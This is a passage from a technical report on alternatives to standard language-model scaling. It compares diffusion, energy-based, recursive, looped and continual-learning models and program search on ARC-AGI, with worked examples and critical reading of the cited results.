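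The small remaining lead doesn't prove that autoregressive models are better. The diffusion loss is an upper bound, so the true loss may be lower. Xu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for the autoregressive models, but reused that weight decay for the diffusion models without tuning them separately. The gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.02 as the models grow, so larger diffusion models might overtake autoregressive ones again. Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that weak regularization of the autoregressive models explains most of the advantage reported earlier for diffusion.

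Their comparison uses much smaller models and less text than the code experiment of Ni and colleagues, and it measures loss, which can be misleading when a model is trained repeatedly on the same data. Ni and colleagues found that an autoregressive model's test scores kept improving after its loss on new text had started to rise. Suppose a model's loss on the right answer to a question rises from 2 to 3 nats, while its loss on the wrong answer rises from 3 to 5. Both answers have become less likely, but the right answer is now more likely relative to the wrong one. The claim that diffusion models learn more from 10 billion tokens of code therefore still needs to be tested against a well-regularized autoregressive model, with both scored on programming problems.

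### Using blanks without diffusion

If most of the benefit of diffusion comes from the blanks in the text, an ordinary autoregressive model can get it too. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) describes a test in which an autoregressive model received text with blanks but still predicted the next token. Its loss and test scores were almost identical to those of a full diffusion model.

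Other attempts were less successful. Ni and colleagues improved an autoregressive model by hiding 10% of its input, but it stayed well behind diffusion, and hiding too much ruined it. Prabhudesai and colleagues got no benefit from hiding tokens. They got close to diffusion's loss by training an autoregressive model to read each text in 16 different orders, and concluded that the variety of orders was what mattered. The teams hid tokens in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement.

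Xu and colleagues avoided the damage from too many blanks by training on both versions of each text:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{next}}(x)+0.4\,\mathcal L_{\text{next}}(\tilde x)$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss on the complete text. The second is the same loss on a copy with up to half of the tokens hidden. With strong weight decay already in place, adding the second term lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.35 to 3.32. The estimated benefit is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by ten points, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the score without the method was 45%, which is worse than guessing.

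Kim and colleagues estimated a fivefold saving for ordinary transformers with strong weight decay and ensembles. That is larger than a 1.3-fold saving, or even the threefold saving that Ni and colleagues claim for diffusion. The figures have different baselines, so they can't simply be multiplied.

### Diffusion when text is plentiful

Developers with enough fresh text have less reason to choose diffusion. In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an autoregressive model and a diffusion model, each with 717 million parameters, on 45 billion tokens using the same kind of transformer. The autoregressive model averaged 46.2% on seven tests, and the diffusion model averaged 40.7%. They cite earlier work in which diffusion needed about 16 times the compute to reach the same loss, although its loss fell at a similar rate as compute grew. If that holds, diffusion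 worsens the constant in the scaling law but leaves the exponent about the same.

Lee and colleagues also removed the step that groups letters into tokens, so the models had to work with single bytes. Extrapolation suggests that autoregressive models would match their token-based versions at about $10^{22}$ operations, while diffusion models would need about $4\times10^{26}$, nearly as much as Grok 4's training run. The byte "h" is easy to predict after "t" at the start of an English word, but a diffusion model may have to predict it while the "t" is hidden too. The largest runs used only $2\times10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate for diffusion models is very uncertain. Still, both experiments suggest that reading in a fixed order saves a lot of computation.

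Diffusion models in practical use offer speed more than data efficiency. Ni and colleagues mention several commercial models from 2025, including one from Google DeepMind, that are good at code and mathematics and respond faster than autoregressive models. According to Prabhudesai and colleagues, LLaDA, an open research model with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as Llama 3 8B. Its successor, LLaDA2.0, has 100 billion parameters. DiffusionGemma, from 2026, is about the same size as the autoregressive Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model, so comparing their speed and scores would show what users gain or lose from diffusion.

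### How energy-based models work

An energy-based model takes an input $x$ and a proposed answer $\hat y$ and returns one number, the energy $E(x,\hat y)$. Low energy means that the answer fits the input. To answer a question, the model starts from a random guess and changes it step by step in the direction that lowers the energy:

$$\hat y_{i+1}=\hat y_i-\alpha\,\nabla_{\hat y}E(x,\hat y_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\hat y}E$ gives the direction in which energy rises fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Suppose the answer is a single number and its energy is $(\hat y-3)^2$. With $\alpha=0.25$, a guess of 0 becomes 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625. Each step halves the distance to the best answer, 3. V-JEPA 2's planner also searches for a low score, but it searches over actions rather than answers.

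*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language. The guess is a set of probabilities for the next token, which starts out random. In training, the model improves the guess over a few steps (two in most of the scaling experiments), and the loss compares the final guess with the actual next token. Training adjusts the parameters so that the same steps would end closer to that token. Once trained, the model can take more steps on a difficult token, or make several guesses and keep the one with the lowest energy.

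Their main argument is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. It is easier to see whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall than to find the way out, and someone who can check small mazes can probably check large ones. For the same reason, they expect a model that learns to check answers to do better on unfamiliar problems. But an energy-based language model has no external verifier, such as a proof checker or a test program. It learns its energies from ordinary text, so an answer that repeats a popular myth may have a low energy.

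### Whether energy-based transformers scale better

Gladstone and colleagues report that their models improve up to 35% faster with scale than a modern transformer. This would matter a great deal to the plateau argument if it meant a higher exponent. For example, if the 2022 exponent for data rose from 0.28 to 0.38, training on ten times as much text would cut the part of the gap that depends on data by 58% instead of 48%.

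The evidence for the 35% comes mostly from tiny models. The main experiments on data used models with about 6 million parameters that read no more than 256 tokens at a time, with a check at about 49 million parameters. The largest models had about 800 million parameters. When Gladstone and colleagues measured improvement against compute or the number of parameters, they found only a slight advantage. Compute is the fairer measure because an energy-based model does more computation per token. Tay and colleagues' experience with other designs is another reason to be careful about extending a trend from models this small.

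Running extra steps on each token lowered the energy-based model's perplexity by up to 29% on unfamiliar text, while the ordinary transformer could not improve a token's prediction this way. An ordinary model normally uses extra compute to write out intermediate reasoning, but the models in this test were too small to benefit from that. The result therefore doesn't show that energy-based models would reason better than current products.

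In a more encouraging comparison, an energy-based model predicted its training data slightly worse than a transformer (a perplexity of 33.4 against 31.4) but did better on three of four other data sets, including school mathematics problems. In small experiments with images, the method worked poorly when many answers were correct. When asked for a picture of a giraffe, for example, it often produced a blurred mixture of the possible pictures.

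Training also takes more compute. To learn from its own steps, the model must calculate how changing its parameters would alter the gradient it followed, which requires taking a gradient of a gradient. It must also process a guess alongside each real token, which roughly doubles the compute needed for attention even in the efficient version. Gladstone and colleagues add that poorly chosen step sizes often make training unstable.

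The closest thing to independent support comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built *OpenEBFM*. Its models, which have up to 1.03 billion parameters, use energy to improve an internal list of numbers in one step, rather than to improve the guess itself. That list then helps an ordinary output layer choose the next token. The researchers did not test the design of Gladstone and colleagues, so this is not a replication.

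Pu and colleagues report that their models reach a lower loss than GPT-style models trained on the same number of tokens, and that the gap grows with scale. On OpenWebText, the gap was small, at 0.93 bits per byte against 0.94. They do not compare the models at equal compute, so their models' extra computation per token could explain the gap. Their figures for how much data their models save also conflict. On one data set, they say three of their models needed 4.5, 3.5 and 5.1 billion tokens to match GPT-style models trained on 7 billion, but they put the savings at 0.67, 1.49 and 2.24 billion.

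The largest energy-based model averaged 44.7% on 19 sets of questions after training on one of the data sets, compared with 39.8% for the GPT-style model. Nearly all the GPT-style scores on the larger question sets are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if the model had answered 500 questions from each set, but the energy-based scores are not. The two kinds of model may therefore have answered different numbers of questions, which makes the five-point lead harder to trust.

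Energy-based models will also be hard to test at a much larger scale. According to Pu and colleagues, the standard software for splitting a model across many graphics processors does not yet handle gradients of gradients efficiently, so each of their models had to fit in one processor's memory.

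## Recursive networks and program search

Like energy-based models, some much smaller networks improve their answers over several steps. Researchers have used these networks on puzzles where the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Another way to solve such puzzles is to search for a short computer program that reproduces the examples. The main test for both approaches has been ARC-AGI, Chollet's collection of grid puzzles.

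### Networks that revise their answers

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) describes HRM, a network with 27 million parameters, split into a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates its internal numbers several times, then the slow module updates once using the result, and the cycle repeats. The design imitates brain regions that work at different speeds. HRM started from random parameters, with no pre-training on text, and scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time.

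Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), in which one network with two layers and 7 million parameters does both jobs. Suppose the task is a Sudoku. Let $x$ be the puzzle, $y$ the current attempt at a solution, and $z$ a list of numbers that serves as working notes. One cycle is

$$z\leftarrow f(x+y+z)\ \text{ six times, then }\ y\leftarrow f(y+z)$$

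where $f$ is the network. The network revises its notes six times and then its answer once. Three cycles make a round, which uses the network 21 times, or 42 layers in a row. TRM runs 16 rounds on each puzzle, so its two layers do as much sequential work as a network with 672. A reasoning model gets extra sequential steps by writing out tokens, but TRM gets them without writing anything.

After every round, training compares the network's answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters, so the network learns to improve whatever attempt it starts from. With 1,000 training puzzles, HRM solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and a version of TRM solved 87.4%. A transformer of HRM's size that answered in one pass solved none. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) later raised HRM's score to 96.9% by combining several changes. Wang and colleagues had already claimed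 near-perfect Sudoku accuracy, but in an experiment with 3.8 million training puzzles.

TRM's Sudoku score fell to 79.5% when it had four layers instead of two, with about the same computation. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfits because it has so few puzzles to learn from, but she has no theory of why recursion helps so much. TRM also gives a single fixed answer to each question, which works for Sudoku but not for tasks with many good answers, such as writing a story.

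### What produced the scores

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, analyzed HRM's components in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On unpublished test puzzles, HRM scored 32% for ARC-AGI-1 and 2% for ARC-AGI-2. The first score is impressive for such a small model, but ARC Prize did not consider the second meaningful progress.

The researchers then replaced the fast and slow modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The number of rounds mattered far more. Allowing one revision added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one when answering scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. *Universal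 Reasoning Model* (2025) also notes that later analyses attribute HRM's gains to repetition rather than hierarchy.

HRM also trained on the solved pairs of grids that come with each test puzzle, though never on the hidden answers. This is fair, since a person attempting the puzzle studies the same pairs. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the examples from the 400 test puzzles alone, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. Most of HRM's ability therefore came from practising on the puzzles it was about to face, and fairly little from skills learned on other puzzles.

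When HRM answers, it receives only the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, not the solved pairs. It must have learned during training which rule belongs to that label, so it can't solve a new puzzle until it has been trained again. TRM uses the same kind of label, a list of 512 adjustable numbers for each variant of each puzzle. With 960 puzzles and about 1,000 variants of each, the labels contain roughly 490 million numbers, so the advertised 7 million parameters can't include them.

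The variants come from data augmentation, which makes new training examples by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping their colours. If black stays fixed, the other nine colours can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, and a grid has eight orientations, so one example has about 2.9 million variants. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 per puzzle. HRM produced an answer for each variant, converted the answers back to the original colours and orientation, and submitted the two most common. ARC Prize found that 300 variants worked nearly as well, and that they helped more in training than in choosing the final answers. Augmentation also teaches the network that a puzzle's rule keeps its form when the colours change, which people already know. The figure of a thousand examples therefore understates how much help HRM received.

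Ordinary transformers have since matched or beaten these scores. Vakde reports training a small transformer from scratch in 90 minutes on one graphics card (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes another, which treats each grid as two-dimensional, reads one of the puzzle's solved pairs before answering, and predicts several tokens at once. Cognizant built it to supply candidates for an evolutionary search, but the search disappointed and the model did well on its own. The table gives scores on public puzzles, and the last two rows are the developers' own figures.

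| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer answering in one pass | 27 million | 21% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40% | 5% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | not stated | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | 76% | 17% |

Recursion is one good way to learn more from a few puzzles, but apparently not a necessary one. It also saves less computation than the parameter counts suggest. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing layers reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of sequential computation, and that solving many variants of each puzzle adds to that computation.

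### Looped language models

A looped language model applies the same idea to text. It passes its internal description of the text through one block of layers several times before choosing the next token. *LoopRPT* (2026) writes this as

$$h^{(k+1)}=f\left(h^{(k)},x\right),\qquad k=0,\dots,K-1$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $h^{(k)}$ is the internal description after $k$ passes, and $K$ is the number of passes. An output layer then turns $h^{(K)}$ into probabilities for the next token. A model with 24 layers and four passes does the sequential work of 96 layers but stores the parameters of only 24. It takes about a quarter of the memory of an ordinary 96-layer model and roughly the same computation.

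By October 2026, several groups had released looped models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). Some, such as Ouro, read the prompt once and then work only on the internal description, while others, such as Huginn, reread the prompt on every pass. A large team from ByteDance and several universities built Ouro (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). Looped designs have begun to scale to general language modelling, according to *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026).

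The method has therefore carried over to open-ended text, but only in models at most about a ninth the size of Gemma 4 31B. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes looped models as unreliable when they are given more passes. One hope had been that a user could add passes for a hard question, much as a reasoning model writes more steps.

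There is also little reason to expect looping to reduce the need for data the way TRM seemed to. TRM learned narrow tasks in which every example had one right answer, and people could create more examples by swapping colours or digits. Swapping words in a page of history would not produce a thousand equally valid pages. Looped models still learn mostly by predicting the next token, and they need training text about history to write about it.

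### Searching for a program

Program search looks for a rule by writing candidate programs, running each on the examples, and keeping those that give the right outputs. Suppose the programs can use five operations: flip the grid left to right, flip it upside down, rotate it a quarter turn clockwise, drop every coloured cell to the bottom of its column, and turn blue cells red. In this made-up puzzle, B is a blue cell, R is a red cell and a dot is a black one.

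```
   Example 1            Example 2            New grid

B . .     . . .      . B .     . . .      B . .
. . .  →  . . .      . . .  →  . . .      B . B  →  ?
. . .     R . .      B . .     R R .      . . .
```

None of the five operations solves example 1 alone. Of the 25 programs with two operations, four fit: turn red and drop, or turn red and flip upside down, each in either order. Example 2 rules out the two programs that flip, because they would leave one red cell at the top. The other two give the same result on every grid. On the new one, the left column ends up with two red cells at the bottom, and the right column with one.

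Two examples were enough because there were so few candidates. In general, suppose there are $b$ operations, the program has $\ell$ steps, the solver has $m$ examples, and a wrong program has a chance $p$ of fitting any one of them. If those chances are independent, the expected number of wrong programs that fit every example is about

$$b^{\ell}\,p^{m}$$

The table uses 100 operations, three examples, a chance of 1%, and a computer that tests a million programs a second.

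| Steps | Candidate programs | Wrong programs that fit | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 thousand | 0.01 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 12 days |
| 8 | 10 quadrillion | 10 billion | 317 years |
| 10 | 100 quintillion | 100 trillion | 3 million years |

If a two-step program fits all three examples, it is almost certainly right. A ten-step program that fits is probably wrong, because a vast number of wrong ten-step programs also fit, and it would take more than ten examples to bring their expected number below one. So search usually starts with the shortest programs and stops at the first that fits. This preference for short programs resembles the argument from compression.

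A neural network can apply this preference too. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists the paper on CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, among the 2025 prize-winning papers. For each puzzle, CompressARC starts from random parameter values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, looking for the values that describe it most briefly. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

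### Guiding the search

People usually start with the operations that seem most likely to work. Someone who sees coloured cells end up at the bottom of a grid will think of dropping them before thinking of rotation. A neural network can learn to estimate from the examples how probable each operation is, and the solver then tests the most probable programs first.

If the network gives a program probability $q$, the solver will reach it within the first $1/q$ candidates, because at most $1/q$ programs can be that probable. Suppose the network gives the right operation a probability of 30% at each of ten steps. The whole program has a probability of about 0.000006, so the solver finds it within 170,000 attempts. These take a fifth of a second, whereas a search without guidance might take three million years.

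The speedup disappears if the program contains steps to which the network assigns very low probabilities. If it gives three of the ten operations a probability of 0.01% each instead of 30%, the search may take about 145 years. A guided search is therefore fast for combinations that resemble the network's training data, but much slower for new ones.

A solver can also shorten the search by reusing pieces of programs it saved from earlier puzzles. If the ten-step program consists of two saved five-step pieces, the solver has to find only two steps. With 100 saved pieces added to the 100 basic operations, there are 40,000 two-step programs to test.

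Chollet and Mike Knoop, who also co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, started a laboratory called Ndea in 2025 to develop program search guided by deep learning. One of its researchers, Konstantin Schürholt, led the analysis of HRM. ARC Prize describes HRM as a hidden form of program search, because training writes a program for each puzzle into the network's parameters. It also suspects that HRM will not generalise, because these programs never become explicit. That guess is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it, and Ndea has an interest in explicit programs doing better.

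Most recent systems use a language model as the guide. The model writes a whole program in Python or another language instead of choosing from a fixed list of operations. The system runs the program on the examples and reports any errors. In the puzzle above, the model might first write a program that drops the cells but leaves them blue. The system would show that the cells should be red, and the model would add a line to recolor them.

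Chollet and colleagues describe several variations. Eric Pang's system writes Python and builds a library of useful pieces as it goes. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, also trains the language model on its own search attempts, so that it guides the search better. Jeremy Berman's system evolves instructions in ordinary English, which a language model then follows.

The company Poetiq wrapped a similar cycle of writing and checking around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues add that the systems of this kind they had seen were built for one domain.

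### Recent ARC Prize winners

The foundation's yearly competition limits how much computing an entry may use and blocks internet access, so entries can't use the large commercial models. In 2025, NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at about 20 cents per puzzle. NVIDIA reports that the team used a language model with 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on many synthetic puzzles, then briefly on the examples of each test puzzle before it answered. Like HRM, this method stores the puzzle's rule in the model's parameters and produces no explicit program. The runner-up, a masked diffusion model that revises its own answers, scored 16.53%.

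A year later, four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, and the winning score was 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, competed with the Fields Model initiative in Vienna. The initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, attributes the result to open-source AI running offline. Faisal credits this year's gains to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test but doesn't explain how either contributed, so the score alone is not evidence for program search. He also reports a score of 35.69% on the public leaderboard for a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch. That is far above TRM's 8%, although the two scores may come from different puzzles.

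Code played a clearer part in the competition on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games. ARC Prize gave its first milestone award of 2026 to Tufa Labs' system, in which a small open-source language model plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the competition with a score of 72.56%. Alexis Fox and colleagues won best paper for a system that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done in a game and lets it search that record with code.

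### Symbols or scale

Marcus argues that hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbols will succeed where language models alone fall short, and these systems partly support his argument. A Python program applies its rule exactly to every grid, and running it checks the model's work without relying on the model to evaluate itself. Poetiq's gain came from adding a procedure around a model without changing its parameters, so more pre-training can't explain it.

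The case for scaling is that the language model does the hard part, which is picking out the programs worth trying. The table of search times shows how quickly search fails without that guidance. Chollet and colleagues, who are sceptical of scaling, say that this kind of refinement works only if the underlying model already has enough knowledge of the domain. Gemini 3 Pro also solved 31% of the puzzles without Poetiq's help, more than the specialised system that won the 2025 competition.

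Some of the credit may belong to repeated correction against known examples, which may be what these methods have in common, rather than to either side's approach. Berman's programs are English sentences, which no interpreter can run exactly, yet his system also works by proposing, checking and revising. TRM revises its answers without symbols or language. The form of the program might therefore matter less than Marcus thinks. Testing this would require giving the same language model the same number of attempts with Python programs and with English instructions, then repeating the comparison with a larger model.

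For the plateau argument, how the credit is divided matters less than whether the techniques behind the gains were within reach. They were, which weakens the fourth premise, though how much depends on whether the gains extend beyond puzzles. A procedure that people design for one task may be useless on the next. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-built set of instructions and tools, scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Later systems did much better on hidden games.

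Program search also needs a way to check whether a program is right. A grid puzzle comes with solved examples, and a user can test a spreadsheet formula on rows with known answers, but a legal argument has no such test. A program may still help with parts of legal work, such as finding every case that cites a particular law.

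## Models that keep learning while in use

A language model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so working through a problem today won't make the same problem any easier for it tomorrow, unless someone supplies the solution. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

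### Why the parameters stay fixed

Developers fix the parameters partly to save computation, since training on a token takes about three times as much as reading one. Millions of people also share the same copy of a model. If each person's conversations changed the parameters, everyone would need a separate copy, and a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes. If people shared the changes instead, one user's private messages might turn up in another user's answers. Developers also test a model before releasing it, and those tests would mean less if the model kept changing.

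A model can still learn from its prompt until the conversation ends, but the prompt's length is limited. An assistant that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token prompt in five days and process 50 million tokens in a working year. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a 50-million-token prompt would take about 2,500 times as many comparisons as a million-token one.

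### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model on whatever it encounters. This tends to damage what the model already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A simple model might multiply each of two inputs by a separate parameter and add the results. Both parameters start at 0. The model first learns that the input (1, 1) should give 1, which moves both parameters to 0.5. It then learns that (1, 0) should also give 1. Only the first parameter affects this answer, so training raises it to 1 and leaves the other at 0.5. The new answer is right, but (1, 1) now gives 1.5.

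Parameters of 1 and 0 would have given both correct answers. Training didn't find them because the new example contains no information about the old one. The network forgot even though it had enough capacity for both, whereas Behrouz and colleagues describe forgetting as a natural consequence of fitting information into a network with limited capacity.

Alternating between the two examples would solve the problem, and developers often mix old data with new for this reason. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks:

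$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how much the old answers depend on parameter $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty protects old knowledge, but each new task leaves fewer parameters free to change.

### Whether notes and retraining are enough

Some people consider the lack of continual learning the main barrier to general intelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, not because of raw intelligence. He compared having models rely on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-domain test by Hendrycks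 and colleagues, which points to the same weakness.

The usual reply is that long prompts, notes and periodic retraining may be enough. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games support this. Its parameters did not change during a game, yet it scored well with only its own notes and much better when it also kept its private reasoning. But a game is much shorter than a career, and the gap between the two scores suggests that notes can leave out a lot.

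Adding a note leaves the earlier ones intact, which is one clear advantage over changing the parameters. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that all updates to a network share the same parameters, so each can alter how the model recalls earlier material. The paper proposes a formula in which this interference grows with experience, but the formula is a hypothesis that has not been established by measurement.

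Periodic retraining is affordable if one update serves everyone. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion new tokens mixed with nine billion old ones takes about $4\times10^{21}$ operations, less than 1% of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Training a separate update for every customer would be much harder to afford.

The reply seems convincing for facts. It is weaker for skills people learn through practice, because someone who has done a job for a year often can't write down everything they have learned.

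### Memories of a fixed size

State-space models, such as Mamba, make long inputs cheaper to process. Like the older LSTM, they read text in order and keep a summary of fixed size:

$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t$$

Here $x_t$ describes the new token and $h_t$ is the summary after reading it. $A_t$ determines how much of the old summary to keep, and $B_t$ determines what to add. Every token takes the same amount of computation, so ten times the text takes ten times the computation, whereas the number of comparisons in attention would grow a hundredfold.

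A model that needs less compute to process long inputs does not necessarily need less training data. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) compared models with 760 million parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens. On eight language tests, Mamba averaged 47.2%, its successor Mamba2 48.3% and a transformer 48.6%.

A fixed-size summary also has to leave things out. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) derives a limit on the number of separate items, $n$, that such a memory can recall:

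$$n\le\frac{\text{bits in the memory}}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2V-1}$$

$V$ is the number of possible tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. With a million numbers of 16 bits each, 32,000 possible tokens and an error rate of 10%, the limit is about 1.3 million items, however long the input.

In practice, models can fail long before they reach such a limit. When Behrouz and colleagues hid one number in a long text, Mamba2 found it 98% of the time when the text was 2,000 tokens long, but never when it was 16,000. The model had trained on passages of 4,000 tokens, so the unfamiliar length may explain part of the drop.

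### Training on the input

Test-time training stores the input in the model's parameters. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a method in which a model keeps training to predict the next token as it reads. By the last page of a long manual, its parameters contain a compressed version of the earlier pages.

An ordinary model is poorly prepared for this, because pre-training rewards it for good predictions before any such update. The method therefore trains the model for how well it will predict afterwards. In simplified form, it looks for starting parameters $\theta$ that minimise

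$$\mathcal L_{\text{next}}\left(\theta-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{read}}(\theta)\right)$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{read}}$ is the loss on the text already read, $\mathcal L_{\text{next}}$ is the loss on the text that follows, and $\eta$ is the size of the update. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the model is learning how to learn.

The model normally loses what it learns this way once the input is gone, so Behrouz and colleagues class test-time training as a form of learning from the prompt. A developer could save the updated parameters, but would then have to deal with the model forgetting what it learned earlier.

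### How Titans decides what to remember

Titans combines attention over recent text with a small neural network that acts as a longer-term memory. For each token $x_t$, the model produces a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, which are roughly a label and the content to file under it. The memory $M$ should return the value when it receives the key, so its error is

$$\ell(M_{t-1};x_t)=\left\|M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\right\|^2$$

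The memory then updates itself by the rule

$$S_t=\eta_tS_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};x_t),\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ measures surprise. Suppose the memory is a single number, currently 2, the key is always 1, and $\theta_t$ is 0.25. If we ignore the other terms, a new value of 2.2 raises the memory by 0.1, while a value of 10 raises it by 4.

The term $\eta_tS_{t-1}$ carries part of the previous change forward. Behrouz and colleagues included it because whatever follows a surprising event may be worth remembering even if it isn't surprising itself. The term repeats the earlier correction and contains nothing about the later tokens, but it seems to help, since perplexity rose from 27.0 to 29.0 without it.

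The factor $\alpha_t$ makes the memory fade, and removing it did about as much harm. If $\alpha_t$ were 1% at every token, half of any stored change would be gone after 69 tokens. At 0.01%, that would take about 6,900 tokens. The model sets $\alpha_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\theta_t$ separately for each token. This matters because surprise alone is a poor guide to importance. For example, random serial numbers and typing errors are surprising whether or not they are important.

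The Titans models had between 170 million and 760 million parameters. At the largest size, the best versions averaged 52.5% on the language tests, compared with 48.6% for the transformer. One version still found a hidden number 97% of the time in 16,000 tokens of text.

*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and unspecified design choices made the Titans results difficult to reproduce. In a small test in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a Titans memory stored 10 to 50 facts perfectly, judging by its training loss, but could freely recall at most 40% of them. This test is weak evidence because the memory was tiny and the paper promotes a rival method that looks facts up in a table.

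### Nested Learning and Hope

The Titans team and Meisam Razaviyayn developed the idea further in *Nested Learning*. They observe that a transformer has only two speeds of learning. Attention responds to every token, while the feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training, never change. Their model, Hope, adds speeds in between. It passes the output of a modified Titans memory through a chain of feed-forward blocks, and block $j$ updates once every $C_j$ tokens:

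$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\sum_{i=t-C_j+1}^{t}\eta_i\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_j;x_i)$$

Over a million tokens, a block that updates every 1,000 tokens ($C_j=1{,}000$) would change 1,000 times, and one with $C_j=100{,}000$ would change ten times. If the fast block overwrites something useful, the slow one may still have it. The modified Titans memory also learns to adjust its own keys, values and step sizes.

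The table compares Hope with Titans and a transformer. The last two rows come from models trained on about 50 billion tokens.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text, 760 million parameters (lower is better) | 24.2 | 20.1 | 18.7 |
| The same, 1.3 billion parameters | 17.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| Average on eight language tests, 760 million | 50.1% | 51.7% | 52.3% |
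| The same, 1.3 billion | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Finding one number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Finding the right entry among several in 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% |

Hope may need as little as a third of the training data that a transformer needs. The smaller Hope model, trained on 30 billion tokens, performed nearly as well as the larger transformer, which was trained on 100 billion. However, Hope also uses extra computation to update itself as it processes text.

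It is unclear whether Hope's advantage over the transformer grows with scale. Its lead on the language tests rose from 2.2 points at the smaller size to 4.7 at the larger, but its lead in loss on Wikipedia text shrank from 0.26 to 0.22 nats. Two sizes are too few to tell whether Hope improves the exponent of the scaling law or only the constant.

In the last two rows, Hope's fixed-size memory makes it score lower than the transformer, which can use every earlier token. A version of Hope that keeps full attention scored 60.8% on the final test, about the same as the transformer.

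To test continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters so that their feed-forward blocks could update. In one test, the models had to sort bank customers' questions and other short texts into categories that arrived in stages. Hope did better than both elastic weight consolidation and an unconverted Llama with examples in its prompt.

In a harder test, the models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from material in their input. An ordinary Llama did much worse when it learned the two in sequence than when it learned each alone. A Hope model with three extra levels of memory learned them in sequence and almost matched the scores the ordinary model got when it learned each alone. This is the best evidence here that updating memory at several speeds reduces forgetting, but two languages in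 one session are far less than a person learns in a year.

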